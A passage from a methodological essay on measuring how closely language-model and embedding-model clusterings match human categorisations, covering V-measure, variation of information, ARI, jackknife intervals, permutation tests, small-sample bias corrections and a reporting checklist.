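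| Reddit discussions | 0.42 | 63.2%, 74.4% | 100% |
| Sentences on various topics | 0.15 | 41.8%, 66.3% | 83.3% |
| Academic papers from arXiv | −0.001 | 35.3%, 63.2% | 84.6% |

The annotators averaged 49.2% on the academic papers. *HUME* attributes this low score to the task, since many papers belong to several fields. For example, a paper on learning from sound and video together could be grouped under computer vision, audio processing or machine learning.

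The model's lead of 35 points has several possible explanations. The model may have learned the conventions behind the labels, the explanation *HUME* favours. It may also encode more knowledge of the subjects than the annotators had; they worked in language technology and had no special training for the task. The benchmark's usual procedure also gives the clustering algorithm the correct number of groups, while the annotators had to choose the number themselves. None of these explanations implies that the model's categories are closer to people's. Testing that would require comparing the model's groups with each annotator's, but *HUME* compares both only with the labels.

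The human scores also indicate less agreement than they appear to, because the V-measure is not corrected for chance. Two unrelated ways of dividing the 30 papers into six equal groups would score 30% on average. With ten groups of three, the average would be 56%, which is above the annotators' 49.2%.

*HUME* reports that models do best relative to people where people disagree most. Part of this pattern is inevitable, because two people who disagree can't both match the same labels. *HUME* recommends replacing the task that uses academic papers. This is sensible for a benchmark that ranks embedding models, but in a study of human categories the disagreement is itself a result.

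Two annotators give only one person–person score, so the table can't show how much such scores vary. *HUME* treats the range between the two annotators' V-measures as a 95% confidence interval, but the range between two randomly drawn people's scores contains the median person's score only half of the time. The annotators were also a narrow sample, as all were co-authors of the paper and men aged 20 to 35.

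### When models agree with each other more than people do

In *Where can AI be used?*, Cai, YeckehZaare and colleagues (2026) compared people with each other, people with AI, and AI systems with each other. Seven of the researchers assigned 30 AI applications to a detailed hierarchy of work activities, as did three versions of a procedure that uses GPT-5.1. Because they all used the same named categories, the study could measure agreement with a weighted kappa and with Wu–Palmer similarity, which is higher when two categories share a more specific parent in the hierarchy.

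People agreed with the AI versions about as much as with each other, or slightly more. The AI versions agreed with one another significantly more than people did, which is not surprising because all three used the same underlying model. Models from different companies might not agree as closely.

A simple calculation shows how these results can be consistent with each other. Suppose each item has a most popular category, which each person chooses 80% of the time. If the remaining answers rarely match, two people agree on about 64% of the items. A model that always chose the most popular category would agree with each person 80% of the time, more than another person would. A model that chose it for only 80% of the items would agree with each person about 64% of the time, as another person would, even if it gave the same answers in every run.

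Pooling many people's answers removes their scattered mistakes, but pooling many runs of the consistent model leaves its mistakes in place. Matching the person–person average therefore doesn't make a model a good substitute for a group of people, and neither does running any single model repeatedly. Miller and Alexander (2024), in *Human-Interpretable Clustering of Short-Text Using Large Language Models*, had 39 people name groups of Twitter profiles and ran ChatGPT 39 times on the same task. The repeated runs measure how much ChatGPT's answers vary, but they aren't equivalent to 39 independent judges.

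Cai and colleagues also asked the seven people to compare the AI's answers with their own. The seven rated about 81% of the AI's answers as equally good or better. They saw the AI's reasons before deciding, which may have persuaded them in some cases.

### The partition people would endorse on reflection

People's first sorting may not be the one they would stand by. Those who put the dolphin with the fish might move it after hearing that dolphins breathe air and nurse their young. Write A for the stated partition, A* for the one they would endorse on reflection and B for the model's. The triangle inequality then gives

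|VI(A\*,B) − VI(A,B)| ≤ VI(A,A\*).

If the stated partition is within e bits of the reflective one, the model's distance from the reflective partition is within e bits of its measured distance from the stated one.

Moving the dolphin to the furry animals changes the human partition by 0.571 bits. Model X is 1.623 bits from the stated partition, so it must be between 1.052 and 2.194 bits from the new one, and the actual distance is 1.112 bits. Model L's distance rises from 0.667 to 1.238 bits, the largest increase the triangle inequality allows, so Model L is now farther from the human partition than Model X. The inequality rules out such a reversal only if the two models' distances differ by more than 2e.

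Nobody can observe what people would endorse after unlimited reflection, so e has to be assumed or estimated. Researchers could estimate it by giving people relevant facts and time to discuss them, then asking them to sort again.

The ARI and adjusted mutual information (AMI) give no such bound because they don't satisfy the triangle inequality. Suppose people first group only the dog with the horse, leaving every other animal on its own, and later also pair the robin with the finch. The ARI between these two partitions is 0.66, which is 0.34 short of perfect agreement. A model that pairs only the robin with the finch has an ARI of −0.02 with the first partition and 0.66 with the second, so its score changes by about 0.68, which is more than 0.34. The AMI values are almost the same as the ARI values. The correlation distance does give such a bound.

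### Other people or other items

A confidence interval should match the conclusion a researcher wants to draw. Resampling people shows how much the score might change with a different group of participants and the same items. The researcher repeatedly draws a new group of the same size from the participants, allowing repeats, and recalculates everything, including any consensus partition. The researcher should resample people rather than pairs of people, because the 190 pairs among 20 participants still come from only 20 people. Each recalculation should skip comparisons between two copies of the same person, which would always agree perfectly.

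*Sample Size Requirements for Stable Clustering of Free Partition Sorting Data* (Harloff, Stringer and Perry, 2013) examined how many participants a sorting study needs, using six datasets that included kinship terms, colours and website contents. How quickly the clusters stabilised as the sample grew depended on the subject matter, the clustering method and the number of clusters. A sample large enough for one kind of item may therefore be too small for another.

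Resampling items shows how much the score might change with other items of the same kind. This is useful if the twelve animals are a sample of animals in general, but not if they are all the items on a website menu. Severiano, Carriço and colleagues (2011), in *Evaluation of Jackknife and Bootstrap for Defining Confidence Intervals*, simulated populations with known agreement and drew 1,000 samples from each. The jackknife, which leaves out one item at a time, gave more accurate intervals than the bootstrap, which redraws items with repeats, especially when agreement was low. A likely reason is that two copies of one item are always together in both partitions, which inflates agreement. With twelve animals, an average of 1 in 12 redrawn pairs would be two copies of the same animal.

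The jackknife calculates a value for each item,

n × S − (n − 1) × Sᵢ,

where S is the score for all n items and Sᵢ is the score without item i. The standard error is the standard deviation of these values divided by √n. Without the bat, Model X's ARI rises from 0.3125 to 0.45, and without the dog it falls to 0.267. The standard error for all twelve animals is 0.26, so an approximate 95% interval runs from −0.20 to 0.83. With 36 animals in the same proportions, the ARI would be 0.40 and the interval would still run from 0.17 to 0.64. Scores from 30 items, the number *HUME* used in each clustering task, are about as uncertain.

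When two models sort the same items, their scores share some of this uncertainty. Calculating the difference between the scores each time an item is left out is therefore better than checking whether their separate intervals overlap.

### What a permutation test adds

Qannari, Courcoux and Faye developed a permutation test for free sorting in 2014 that compares the real score with scores from shuffled items. The null hypothesis is that the agreement is random, with an ARI of zero. Tellaroli and Courcoux (*cc_test_ari*) and Castura (*ARI*) document software based on the test.

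Model X passes the permutation test at the usual 5% level, because only 1 shuffle in 25 scores at least as high, but its jackknife interval includes zero. These results are compatible because the test concerns only these twelve animals, while the interval concerns animals in general. Beating chance is a low standard for a model trained on human writing, and the person–person score is a much more useful one.

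### Bias in small samples

Entropies calculated from a small sample tend to be too low because the sample misses rare groups and combinations. The Miller–Madow correction adds (k − 1)/(2n ln 2) bits to each entropy, where k is the number of non-empty groups or cells and n is the sample size. The joint entropy usually needs the largest correction because it has the most cells. Without the correction, mutual information therefore tends to be too high and VI too low, which makes people and the model look more alike than they are.

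If the twelve animals are a sample, the correction raises Model X's VI from 1.623 to 1.983 bits. With 1,200 animals in the same proportions, it would add less than 0.004 bits. The correction is only approximate when most cells are empty. If two clusterings each sort 30 items into ten groups, at least 70 of the 100 cells are empty, and we can't tell from the data which of those would contain items in a larger sample.

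In *Fast and Accurate Estimates for External Clustering Validation Measures*, Sanz-González and Martínez show that with this correction, the bias in VI and mutual information shrinks faster than 1/t, where t is the number of sampled items. Their proof doesn't cover AMI or the normalized scores.

They also show that the ARI can be estimated from a random sample of pairs. This would suit a collection of 100,000 documents, which nobody could sort by hand. People could judge whether the two documents in each sampled pair belong together, without defining any groups. The bias and variance of the estimate both shrink in proportion to 1/t, where t is now the number of pairs, so halving the standard error takes four times as many pairs. Fine categories need a large sample because few random pairs belong together. With 34 categories of equal size, only about 29 of 1,000 pairs would.

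### A reporting checklist

Besides the details of how they obtained the partitions, researchers should report:

- the measure, including its denominator or the base of its logarithm, and the data weights;
- the number and sizes of the groups on each side, and both conditional entropies;
- the average person–person score and the number of people behind it;
- the average person–model score on the same items, and how many people have a lower average than the model;
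- the score against a consensus partition, the rule that produced the consensus, and whether each person's own sorting contributed to the reference;
- any camps among the participants, with a separate score for each;
- an interval from resampling people, and one from resampling items if the items are a sample;
- the result of any permutation test, described only as evidence against chance;
- any correction for small samples, with the uncorrected score beside it;
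- the assumed or measured value of e, if the conclusion concerns what people would endorse on reflection;
- the individual sortings and the overlap tables, so that others can calculate a different measure.
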